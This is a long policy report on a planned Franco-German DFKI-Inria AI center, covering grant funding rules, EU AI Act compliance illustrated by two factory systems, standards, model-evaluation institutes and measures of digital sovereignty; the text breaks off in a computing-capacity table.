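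To cost a project, partners add up salaries, equipment, outside services and overheads. German rules count only the value a machine loses during the project, unless the project uses it up. Horizon Europe adds a flat 25 percent for overheads to most direct costs, whatever the real overheads are. In a growing share of its grants, the Commission pays fixed sums for completed work packages instead of checking invoices, so partners who underestimate the work have to cover the extra costs themselves.

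For the German program, partners first submit an outline of up to 20 pages, normally in German, through a government website. They can submit at any time, but the ministry reviews outlines only on set dates. Inria has to apply separately to a French funder, with different forms and often a different deadline. The two descriptions of the project have to be kept consistent, which is tedious work that a center's office could do well.

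The ministry judges the competing outlines on their work plan, the originality of the idea, its market prospects, the jobs it may create and whether the partners can afford their share. It also favors free open-source software. If it rates an outline well and has the money, it invites a full application, which it can still reject.

In Horizon Europe, the partners sign a grant agreement with the Commission and a consortium agreement with each other. In the German program, each partner receives its own funding decision, and German partners may not start work or order equipment for the project until theirs arrives. If the French funder approves the project in March and the German funder in September, the people Inria has hired wait six months for their German colleagues to start. After the project ends, partners have six months to account for the money, and they must keep the documents on any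 state aid for ten tax years.

### State aid and funding rates

EU law generally forbids governments from giving particular companies money that distorts competition. A government that wants to give such aid must notify the Commission and wait for approval. The General Block Exemption Regulation (GBER) exempts common kinds of aid from this requirement, including research grants, as long as they stay within fixed percentages of a project's costs. The closer a project is to the market, the lower the percentage. A large company can normally get up to half its costs for industrial research but only a quarter for experimental development, such as building and testing a prototype.

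Under the German rules for the IPCEI's associated partners, the percentages rise by 10 points for a medium-sized company and 20 for a small one. A company of any size gets another 15 points if, for example, it works with a research institute that bears at least a tenth of the costs and is free to publish. No company can receive more than €25 million per project.

Public money for an institute's independent research isn't state aid, so governments can fund up to 100 percent of that research. The money becomes indirect aid to a company if the institute then passes the results to that company for less than they are worth. The institutes avoid this by keeping the rights to their inventions or selling them at a market price. Small benefits, such as a free test in a DFKI laboratory, can count toward the €300,000 in minor aid that a company may receive over three years.

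In a hypothetical €10 million project to build an AI system for a factory, a large German manufacturer has costs of €4 million, a small German company €1.5 million, DFKI €2.5 million and Inria €2 million. The shares are invented, but the German rates are those of June 2026. The last column shows the same costs in a Horizon Europe innovation action, where companies get up to 70 percent of their costs and non-profit organizations up to 100 percent.

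| Partner | Costs | Rate | Grant | Own money | Grant from Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | €4.0m | 40% | €1.6m | €2.4m | €2.8m |
| Small company | €1.5m | 60% | €0.9m | €0.6m | €1.05m |
| DFKI | €2.5m | 90% | €2.25m | €0.25m | €2.5m |
| Inria | €2.0m | 100% | €2.0m | none | €2.0m |
| Total | €10.0m | | €6.75m | €3.25m | €8.35m |

The manufacturer's rate is the basic 25 percent plus a cooperation bonus of 15 percentage points, and the small company gets another 20 points. Without the cooperation bonus, the two would lose a total of €825,000. DFKI's rate is 90 percent if the ministry funds it on a full-cost basis, in which case the ministry expects an institute to pay at least a tenth of the costs itself. A tenth is €250,000, about five times DFKI's surplus for 2025.

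Inria's €2 million is the least certain line in the table. The German ministry funds only organizations with an establishment in Germany, so the money would have to come from France unless an Inria office on DFKI's campus met the condition, which lawyers would have to check. French funders often pay public institutes only for additional costs, such as new staff and equipment. If Inria planned to use its permanent researchers, it might have to pay their salaries from its own budget, and the French grant could be much smaller than the amount in the table.

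These four partners would need another partner from a third country to be eligible for Horizon Europe, which looks more generous, and they would then have a one-in-six chance of success. The German program's success rate isn't published, so bidders can't yet tell which program offers more on average.

The small company may have more trouble raising its €600,000 than the manufacturer has raising its €2.4 million. The ministry wants proof that each company can afford its share, which a startup with a good idea but little cash may be unable to provide. The partners could give the startup less of the work or find an investor before they apply.

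In its December 2025 notice, the ministry offered an exceptional bonus of 25 percentage points for cross-border projects within the IPCEI and capped the funding rate at 70 percent. The June 2026 rules dropped that bonus and lowered the cap to 60 percent. In the example, a small company that met the conditions would have received €150,000 more under the earlier terms. The June rules also omit the December notice's usual minimum of €20 million for consortia, which would have excluded this project.

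The present GBER expires on 31 December 2026, and the European Commission planned to bring a revised version into force the next day. The draft includes a new category of "applied research", according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*. Universities were still asking for amendments on 28 October, in The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026). The German rules end six months after the present GBER does, unless the Commission extends the GBER without major changes. Without an extension, a consortium that submits an outline on 30 April 2027 would have only two months to obtain a grant, which is hardly realistic. Bidders should ask the ministry what will replace the rules before they write an outline.

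### The French-German industry dialogue

Inria has already helped prepare proposals for the IPCEI, but with Fraunhofer rather than DFKI as its German partner. The French embassy in Berlin started a dialogue on industrial AI in January 2025, when more than 40 people from companies, research and government bodies met there to agree on priorities. Fraunhofer and Inria led the dialogue, and Institut Mines-Télécom joined them in July, according to Fraunhofer (2025). Between September and November, more than 100 industry representatives met researchers and AI suppliers in workshops, each on one field. The grid operators RTE and TenneT, the power companies EDF and E.ON, and Siemens attended the energy workshop in Brussels. Airbus, Mercedes, Michelin and Deutsche Bahn attended the manufacturing workshop near Cologne.

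The results appeared in Fraunhofer, Inria and IMT's *French-German Executive’s Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026), which the three institutes handed to the two economics ministries on 17 April. Five of its seven "sectors" are industries, and the other two are subjects that concern all five.

| Sector | Main proposals | Fit for the center |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Open standards; ways to pay companies for data used in training | Partial |
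| Sovereignty and regulation | A definition for each layer of technology; a label; open-source tools for checking compliance | Good for the tools |
| Healthcare | Joint teams to bring AI into hospitals; shared tests for medical AI; exchange of specialists | Good |
| Manufacturing | Joint pilots; reusable AI components; help for small companies | Very good |
| Media | Licenses and payment for publishers; trusted language models | Weak |
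| Energy | TRAnsFORmES, a program for AI models that respect the physics of the grid | Partial |
| Agrifood | A shared data system; explainable models; monitoring of climate resilience | Partial |

Manufacturing suits the center best. It is one of the three fields the founders want to start with, and they have worked on it together before. The participants complained that general language models are of limited use in a factory because they lack information about the company's own machines and procedures. They want models for particular industries, and the German IPCEI rules provide funding for such models, trained on business and machine data. A joint pilot with two or three factories would be small enough for the institutes to handle.

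In healthcare, the most promising proposal is a consortium that builds reference datasets and agreed measures for testing medical AI. This work requires careful research more than large factories or data centers. NEARBY's planned database of brain signals could be an early contribution. The proposed exchange of doctors, engineers and data scientists also resembles the center's own mobility program. But new ways of paying hospitals for prevention are a matter for health ministries and insurers.

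The energy program is more ambitious. Its models would have to give physically possible answers, since a grid operator can't use a forecast in which more power leaves a line than enters it. Both institutes could contribute methods, but grid companies own the data and would have to lead. In media, the main dispute is over who pays publishers for their texts, and a research center can do little about that. Mobility, another of the center's starting fields, has no chapter of its own, so the dialogue provides no list of partners for it.

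Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives' Dialogue* (2026) describes its proposals as meant to feed into the IPCEI, but the report came too late to shape the first German selection. Germany stopped accepting project outlines for direct participants on 21 January, and matchmaking began in March, but the ministries received the report only in mid-April. Companies could have used some of the results earlier, because the organizers had presented them in Paris in November 2025. The proposals are a decent list of topics, but they lack budgets, lead organizations and starting dates, so a bidder would have to do nearly all the remaining work.

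### What a standing center could speed up

The largest benefit a permanent office can bring to bidding is probably preparation. The German ministry published its rules for associated partners on 27 July 2026 and reviewed the first outlines on 21 August. A group that still had to find partners, agree on ownership and calculate costs had little chance of submitting a serious outline in those 25 days, during the summer holidays. A center could have done so if it already had a model consortium agreement, current cost figures for both institutes and contacts at a few companies.

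Trust between partners also saves time, though this is harder to measure. A manufacturer that has worked with DFKI before may need fewer legal discussions before it shares production data. With a shared roadmap, the institutes could decide in January which calls to enter in the autumn. Fraunhofer announced a joint roadmap for the industry dialogue in 2025, and the center should build on it before writing another.

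None of this affects the funding. Both governments can cut their budgets after a consortium has won, and the German rules make every grant subject to available funds. The two countries will continue to decide separately, and the Commission must also approve the large projects in the IPCEI. Even a well-prepared bid can wait a year for a ministry's signature. The center could limit the disruption by designing projects in which each country's part is worth doing alone for a few months, and by avoiding plans in which the German team can't begin until Inria delivers its software.

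The center also risks becoming good at winning grants while losing sight of the work they were meant to support. DFKI is more exposed to this than Inria because it depends on grants. Warning signs are a bid whose topic changes with each call, a company partner that contributes staff time but no cash, or two institutes that can't explain what they would do differently if they lost. The founders could publish the number of bids alongside the number of wins. If the center's success rate in Horizon Europe stays near one in six after twenty or thirty bids, the office is saving researchers paperwork but not improving their proposals.

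## Showing that an AI system is secure and trustworthy

The research on secure and trustworthy AI that Bär expects from the center will be most useful to companies if it helps their products comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to risk. The Act bans some uses, such as software that infers workers' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons). Makers of high-risk systems must test and document them thoroughly, while most other uses face few requirements.

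Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organization that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name. Organizations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have fewer. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research, as well as most testing before a product reaches the market, so DFKI and Inria can build a laboratory prototype without complying with it. But a company that later wants to sell the prototype will need to know where the data came from and how the researchers tested the system. If nobody kept records during the project, the company may have to repeat much of the work.

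### The dates now in force

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The dates below come mainly from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

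| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; a ban on AI for fake intimate images and child abuse material followed on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August |
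| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as managing workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that sells a high-risk system before the new duties apply to it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. This exemption is therefore of little use for software that its maker keeps improving. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks all the changes in the text of the Act, which makes them easier to follow than in the Omnibus itself.

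### Two systems in one factory

Suppose a factory buys two AI systems. One uses vibration and temperature readings from the factory's presses to predict which will break down in the next two weeks, so the maintenance crew can plan repairs. The other assigns jobs to the workers on each shift based on their past speed and error rates.

The task-assignment system is high-risk. Annex III covers software that allocates tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but never for systems that profile people, as this one does. If the software simply gave the next job to whoever was free, it would probably not be high-risk.

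The failure predictor processes data about machines, so it would normally be high-risk only as a safety component of a regulated product. The Omnibus narrowed that term to components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only optimizes performance or adds convenience has no safety function, and a predictor used to plan repairs probably belongs in that group. It could count as a safety component if it also triggered an emergency stop to protect the operator, or if the factory gave up manual inspections and relied on it to find dangerous faults.

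Even then, most of the Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly, because the Omnibus left AI in machinery to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028. Until standards for those requirements exist, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

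| | Predicting failures to plan repairs | Assigning tasks from workers' behavior |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | No | Yes, under Annex III |
| Main duties under the AI Act | Support for staff knowledge of AI | Risk management, data quality, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, security |
| Check before sale | None | The provider's own assessment, then an entry in an EU database |
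| Information for workers | None required | The employer must tell workers and their representatives before use |
| Other important law | Cybersecurity and product liability | Data protection and the rights of works councils |

The same predictor could also be high-risk elsewhere, for example as a safety component in a public water supply. A team should therefore write down the predictor's intended purpose, users and setting before deciding on its risk class. The Commission published draft guidelines on these decisions in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

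The predictor's maker still has to think about security, because from 11 December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, will require makers of connected software and devices to design them securely and fix flaws after the sale.

### From risk assessment to monitoring

The provider of the task-assignment system starts by listing who could be harmed and how. The software might keep giving heavy work to the fastest people until they get hurt, or penalize someone for a slow month after an illness. The team estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, chooses a countermeasure for each, and checks what risk remains. The team has to repeat this process for as long as the product is in use.

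Next, the team documents where its data come from, what they measure and who is missing from them. If older workers have mostly had older machines, a program trained on their output would attribute the machines' slowness to the workers. To find such errors, the team may need sensitive data, for example on disability. The Omnibus allows using such data only if other data are not sufficient, and the team must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

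Robustness tests show what happens when conditions get worse. For the task-assignment system, testers can remove part of the data or enter false working times, as a supervisor with a grudge might. For the predictor, they can disconnect a sensor or use recordings from a cold winter. They also need to choose the right measure. Suppose that 1 percent of all two-week checks come before a real failure, and that the predictor catches 90 percent of those failures but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other checks. The share of alarms that are genuine is

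r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)) = 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15,

where *p* is the share of checks that precede a failure, *r* the share of failures caught and *f* the rate of false alarms. The predictor is right in about 95 percent of all checks, yet only about one alarm in seven is genuine, and a maintenance crew would soon start to ignore them. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. A useful test report gives missed failures and false alarms separately, and for each type of machine.

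Human oversight means someone can understand the system's output, reject it and stop the system. Kevin Baum of DFKI and several co-authors argued in 2024 that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A shift leader who has to approve 300 assignments in ten minutes has two seconds for each, which is too short for meaningful oversight. The provider could ask the shift leader to approve only unusual assignments and let workers object to the rest.

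After the sale, the provider collects data on how the system performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin. The AI Act requires none of this for the predictor that plans repairs, but its maker should do much of it anyway, because a customer whose production line stops will want to know why the software missed the fault.

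### Only one harmonised standard so far

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no figures. Technical standards are meant to turn such words into procedures. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act, and the Commission checks them against the Act before citing them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

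The first is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers how a provider assigns responsibility, controls changes and keeps documents. A company can do all of this perfectly and still sell a task-assignment system that discriminates against older workers, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes too far in announcing that the standard "changes everything".

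The standards on the system itself are further behind. CEN and CENELEC sent their draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. Their draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), reached the same stage on 28 May, and its catalog entry lists publication for 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, companies could rely on the logging standard from about the start of September 2027, three months before the duties for task-assignment systems begin, which leaves little room for further delay.

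CEN and CENELEC have already decided to skip the usual final vote if the comment stage goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but companies may get a first edition with known faults and have to adapt to a second one soon after.

The Luxembourg government's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, on Portail Qualité, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development. The published ones include reports on the environment and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the AI Act they cover. In the meantime, a provider can comply without harmonised standards, but it has to justify its own methods to the authorities.

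### What DFKI, SystemX and Inria can contribute

DFKI does much of its work on this subject through CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, which Baum heads. The closest French equivalent was Confiance.ai, a program of about €45 million that the research institute SystemX coordinated from 2021 to 2024. Inria took part, along with Airbus, Renault, Thales and other large companies. The partners developed methods and software for every stage of an AI system's life, from specification to maintenance, and tried them on industrial problems such as checking Renault's welds. Like the failure predictor, weld inspection does not assess people, but a missed fault can be expensive.

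In their agreement of May 2024, DFKI and SystemX planned to bring CERTAIN and Confiance.ai closer together as the start of a European network for tools of this kind, and to use their joint expertise in the further development of the AI Act. DFKI announced no budget, joint project or date for a first result. DFKI's membership in the European Trustworthy AI Association, which was set up to continue the work of Confiance.ai, is one small sign that the tie lasted. The simplest way for the center to use this work would be to test one Confiance.ai tool on a DFKI factory system and publish what the tool found and missed.

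In autumn 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research program on evaluating the security and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is more than France and Germany together gave the 21 projects of their first joint AI call. The program belongs to Inria, not the center, but the center's German teams would have good reason to ask how to join.

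Inria researchers have also worked on marking AI-generated content, a duty that has just taken effect. In 2023 a team from Inria and Meta presented Stable Signature, a method for hiding a watermark in generated images. The kind of image generator they used ends with a decoder, a network that turns the model's internal numbers into pixels. The team trained a second network to read 48 hidden bits from an image, then adjusted the decoder until every image it produced contained the same 48-bit signature without looking noticeably different. Because the decoder itself adds the watermark, users of an openly published model can't switch it off by deleting a line of code.

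To check a picture, one extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the signature. In a picture without the watermark, each bit matches by chance with a probability of one half, so the probability of at least τ matches is

P(M ≥ τ) = Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed from i = τ to 48,

where *M* is the number of matches and C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of 48. With τ = 41, a false match happens about three times in ten million pictures. In one test, the team cropped generated images to a tenth of their area and still identified more than 90 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

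That is a strong result against cropping, but other researchers have since shown that people can remove invisible watermarks by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model redraw it. The method is therefore good for tracing images that people share carelessly, but much weaker against someone who wants to deceive. Neither factory system has a use for it, but it could matter to RoGSiLT, the sign language project, if its avatar's videos count as AI-generated content. The team would then have to check that a watermark remains readable after a broadcaster compresses the video.

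### INESIA, DE-AISI and the most capable models

Checking a task-assignment system is product assurance, in which the testers know what the system is for, who will use it and what counts as an error. The most capable general models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have no single purpose. Evaluators therefore try to find out what such a model could do, whoever uses it, such as break into a company's network, help to design a pathogen or escape its operators' control. They need early access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, and specialists in fields such as hacking and biology.

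Product assurance is also far from solved. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported in August that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, was looking for outside experts to check its approach to evaluating products that contain AI. A small company can hardly be expected to have a finished method when the national agency is seeking outside review of its own.

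France and Germany have each assigned the evaluation of advanced models to a national institute. France launched INESIA in early 2025 as a network of existing public bodies, including ANSSI and Inria. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up DE-AISI, ten days before DFKI and Inria signed their agreement. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes DE-AISI as, for now, a virtual institute in Berlin with staff from the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. It will advise the government and has no regulatory powers. The government has not settled its legal form or the exact range of risks it will study. Proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year.

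The Federal Network Agency also enforces the AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may hesitate to show DE-AISI an unreleased model if they fear that the agency will use what it learns against them. They recommend that DE-AISI share only general findings with the regulators.

Under the cooperation agreement of 17 July 2026, INESIA and DE-AISI will share best practices, knowledge and expertise to build up their abilities, according to the conclusions of the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026). The conclusions contain no joint test, budget or deadline. The partnership is meant to complement existing EU and UN frameworks, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

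The center has no announced role in any of this. The ministers' conclusions mention "binational AI research with DFKI and INRIA" under competitiveness, while a separate chapter on society covers AI safety and names only the two national institutes. Inria could take part through INESIA, which it already belongs to. DFKI's connection to DE-AISI is much looser. Politicians in Saarland cited DFKI and neighboring institutions when they campaigned to host the institute in Saarbrücken. Berlin was chosen for the first phase, and the site for the second has not been decided.

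A modest role for the center would make sense, such as developing test methods or lending researchers to the two institutes. France is also seeking wider cooperation. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But the center would be a poor choice to judge the models, because Google and Microsoft, which have both owned shares in DFKI, develop such models.

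### What the think tank could do

The center's planned think tank will have its best opportunity to influence regulation and standards in 2027, because most of the decisions will have been made by 2028. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act interacts with other product laws, and must decide by 2 August which duties it can relax for products that those laws already cover. CEN and CENELEC will be revising their draft standards in the same months.

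Research institutes could give standards committees test results from people who don't sell the product, which the committees often lack. The European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about the transparency of AI standard-setting and the range of experts on the committee that writes the AI Act's standards. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, but a DFKI researcher on a project grant usually can't attend for that long. If DFKI and Inria want to influence standards, paying for one or two people's time on the committees would probably achieve more than another series of policy papers.

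The think tank would also need some independence from its own institutes. DFKI earns part of its income from companies that have to follow these rules. Both governments have also taken a side, calling in the July conclusions for "more ambition" in cutting EU bureaucracy, including in digital law, while keeping relevant standards. Readers will trust the think tank's advice more if each paper lists who paid for it and if the think tank sometimes publishes conclusions its funders dislike.

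The think tank would help companies most by publishing worked examples. It could take a project such as RoGSiLT or the NEARBY exoskeleton and explain how it classified the system, which tests it required and how many working days they took. It would be failing if, after a year, it had held several panels on ethical AI but no company or standards committee could name any of its work that they had used.

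### Does trustworthiness help European firms or slow them down?

At VivaTech 2024, DFKI and Inria held a panel on the opportunities that trusted AI offers to start-ups. The idea is that customers will prefer a system whose maker can prove it works safely. CEN-CENELEC adds that harmonised standards give companies legal certainty. Both arguments are reasonable, but the organizations making them would benefit if companies believed them.

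There is better evidence on ISO 9001, an older, general standard for quality management. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 California employers that had adopted it with similar employers that hadn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. The standard may not have caused all of the difference, since well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. ISO 9001 is also voluntary, so a certificate sets a company apart from its competitors, which a requirement that applies to every provider can't do.

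The task-assignment system will be hard to sell if works councils don't trust it. German employers need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor workers, and in February 2025 a French court suspended an employer's new AI tools because the employer had not finished consulting its works council. A provider with clear test results and a working objection procedure should find negotiations with works councils easier.

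Official sources give some support to the claim that compliance slows firms down. Lawmakers wrote in the Omnibus that the burden had been "heavier than expected", though they blamed late standards and authorities rather than the duties themselves. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That yearly sum is nearly the cost of one DFKI employee, which a carmaker can afford but which is a serious expense for a start-up of eight people. Small companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" may use simplified documentation, which should reduce the cost.

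Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Consumer apps are very different from factory software, and some of those that disappeared may have relied on data they should never have collected. Still, the fall in new apps suggests that privacy rules can stop products before anyone hears about them.

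The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on European companies. For much of the center's planned work in manufacturing, the effect will probably be small, whether positive or negative, because the Act hardly regulates software like the failure predictor. Both the costs and the possible advantage apply mainly to products that make decisions about people or protect their safety. Partners with such products should budget for the testing and documentation from the start.

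## Measuring what the center adds to Europe's digital sovereignty

The French and German governments published a joint definition of digital sovereignty on 17 June 2026, at the fair where DFKI and Inria signed their agreement the next day. They wrote it mainly for the European Commission and the EU's member states, but it is also the obvious standard for judging a center whose founders justify it on grounds of sovereignty.

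### What the two governments mean by sovereignty

The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as being able to build, supply, use, modify and control digital technology, hardware included, securely and on one's own terms. The aim is for the EU, a state, an administration or a private organization to act independently and have "final decision-making authority regarding its processes and activities".

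Other German definitions are narrower. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called having a real choice the core of digital sovereignty, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*. *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026) also includes the ability of the state, business and society to develop and use key technologies and critical infrastructure themselves. A city can have a choice between two American cloud providers without anyone in Europe having developed either service, and a country can have a single homegrown provider that customers can't leave. The joint definition covers both cases, and the governments want stricter requirements where the risk is higher, so a hospital's patient records would need more protection than its less sensitive data.

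The governments define digital sovereignty along six dimensions: enforcing one's own rules, mastering the technology, creating economic value in Europe, protecting data, being able to change suppliers, and running resilient infrastructure. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The paper is not legally binding, leaves out defense and does not require any spending.

One of the paper's criteria for enforcing rules is that a provider's top holding company should have its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the paper but objected to blanket rules on country of origin, and prefers to judge providers by whether they meet specific requirements. This dispute could affect DFKI because it has American shareholders. Another criterion is transparency about the percentage each owner holds.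 DFKI could easily meet it by publishing a current list of these holdings.

The center would do well on the second dimension just by carrying out its founders' plans. Joint research, staff exchanges and work in standards bodies all count toward it, and the founders have announced the first two and plan to advise on the third. However, none of these activities shows that anyone in Europe depends less on a foreign supplier than before. Measuring that dependence requires looking at what happens when a supplier stops providing its product or service.

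### The American order of June 2026

*France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026, Euronews) reports that, in the week before VivaTech, the United States suspended access to the latest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic cut off the access itself, following a US "national security" order, according to *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (Digital Journal, 2026). The countries and customers affected, the legal basis of the order, and how and when the cut ended remain unconfirmed. A company that wants to use the case in its risk planning can look for these details in the order and in Anthropic's notices to customers.

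The cut could happen so quickly because Anthropic sells access to models that run on servers it controls, so customers don't have a copy. Others shared European politicians' worry. Digital Journal covered the risk to Canada's data centers and reported that French intelligence was dropping the American software company Palantir for fear of relying on it too much.

At the fair, Wildberger called reducing technological dependence the geopolitical imperative of the hour. He said Europe had to stop getting in its own way and pool its forces to help start-ups and build globally competitive companies, according to his ministry's release *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026). He wants as many member states as possible to back the definition and write it into future EU laws. His French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, said the first applications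 from a partnership between the German software company SAP and the French model developer Mistral AI show that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of companies and administrations.

The American order made this more urgent, but French and German officials had already been working on the definition since the Berlin summit of November 2025. DFKI and Inria presented their own plans at the Artefact conference that same month.

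### A test for each layer

An AI product rests on several layers, from the chips to the people who can repair it. Suppose a foreign supplier stops delivering one of them. For each layer, let *t* be the time for which users can carry on with what they have, and *r* the time they need to put a replacement into service. If they work on all the layers at once, the interruption lasts

D = max(0, r₁ − t₁, r₂ − t₂, …).

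In an example with invented numbers, a factory uses a language model to read fault reports and suggest repairs. If the model runs on an American company's servers, *t* is zero. Choosing, adapting and testing another model might take 40 working days, so *D* is 40. If the team has already tested a spare model on the factory's own computers, switching takes a day. The chips in those computers hardly matter in the short run because they'll work for years after the last delivery.

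This test is stricter than the governments' method, which lets strong dimensions offset weak ones. Even if the factory has excellent engineers and full control of its data, it will still lose the assistant on the morning of the cut. The test also shows that a small center can help more with models than with chips, since DFKI and Inria could reduce the time needed to replace a model from months to days at little cost but can do almost nothing to speed up the replacement of chips.

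| Layer | Who controls it now | Question for a user | What the center could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, an American company | Does the software run on another maker's chips? | Very little beyond adapting its own software |
| Computing power | European operators with American chips; American companies in much of the commercial cloud | Can we move to another operator within weeks? | Software that runs in several data centers; joint applications for public computing time |
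| Models | Mostly American and Chinese developers | Can we run and change the model without its maker? | Adapted open models and tested spares |
| Data | The companies, hospitals and broadcasters that collect them, often using foreign cloud services | Can we decide who reads them and take them elsewhere? | Shared datasets with clear rights |
| Applications | European companies in many industries, American ones in most office software | Can somebody else maintain it if the maker is sold? | Open code, or licenses with a way to recover the rights |
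| Skills | European universities train many specialists, whom employers worldwide recruit | Do we have people who could build the replacement? | Joint doctorates, exchanges and permanent engineers |

Europe is weakest in chips. Even the planned gigafactories will use American ones, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission hopes that demand from these sites will lead companies to design AI processors in the EU and, "in due course", to make them there. The Dutch company ASML builds machines that makers of advanced chips can't do without. This gives Europe some bargaining power, but it doesn't supply a factory in Saarland with chips.

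Europe has only partial sovereignty over its computing power. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, has put 12 supercomputers into operation, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, and researchers can apply for time on them. Europeans decide who may use these machines, and no foreign company can suddenly switch them off. But the operators will probably have to order American chips again when the current ones need replacing.

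How much a cutoff would affect a model's users depends largely on whether they have a copy. RoGSiLT, the sign language project, may well build on the SONAR model from Meta and Inria, as DFKI's earlier system did. Once a team has downloaded such a model, no government order can stop it from running, though the team may get no further updates and must still respect the license. Under NLLB's non-commercial license, for example, DFKI's researchers could have kept working if the United States had cut off access, but they couldn't have sold the product. For each prototype, the center should record whether the team could keep running the model and whether it may sell what the model produces.

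### EFAI's billion and its computing hours

EFAI, a non-profit laboratory that seven countries launched in December 2026 to do long-term research, is on a very different scale from the center. Press reports put its resources at more than €1 billion and 100 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) a year.

The official Élysée statement supports both figures, but the funding figure is firmer than the computing figure. The first phase "will provide more than 1bn EUR", of which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The countries are "planning" to provide access to 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, also for five years. The Commission still has to help the countries set up the legal body behind the laboratory. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, work should start in the second quarter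 of 2027.

100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop for a year (8,760 hours). The table compares this with other European machines. Its figures for the Telekom site come from Schindera's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, and those for JUPITER come from heise online's *Nvidia wants to anchor itself in the European AI world*. The gigafactory sizes come from Haeck and are mostly lower than those in the Associated Press report.

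| Facility | AI processors | Most GPU-hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, planned access | about 11,400 | 100 million |
| Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia's AI factory | up to 10,000 | 88 million |
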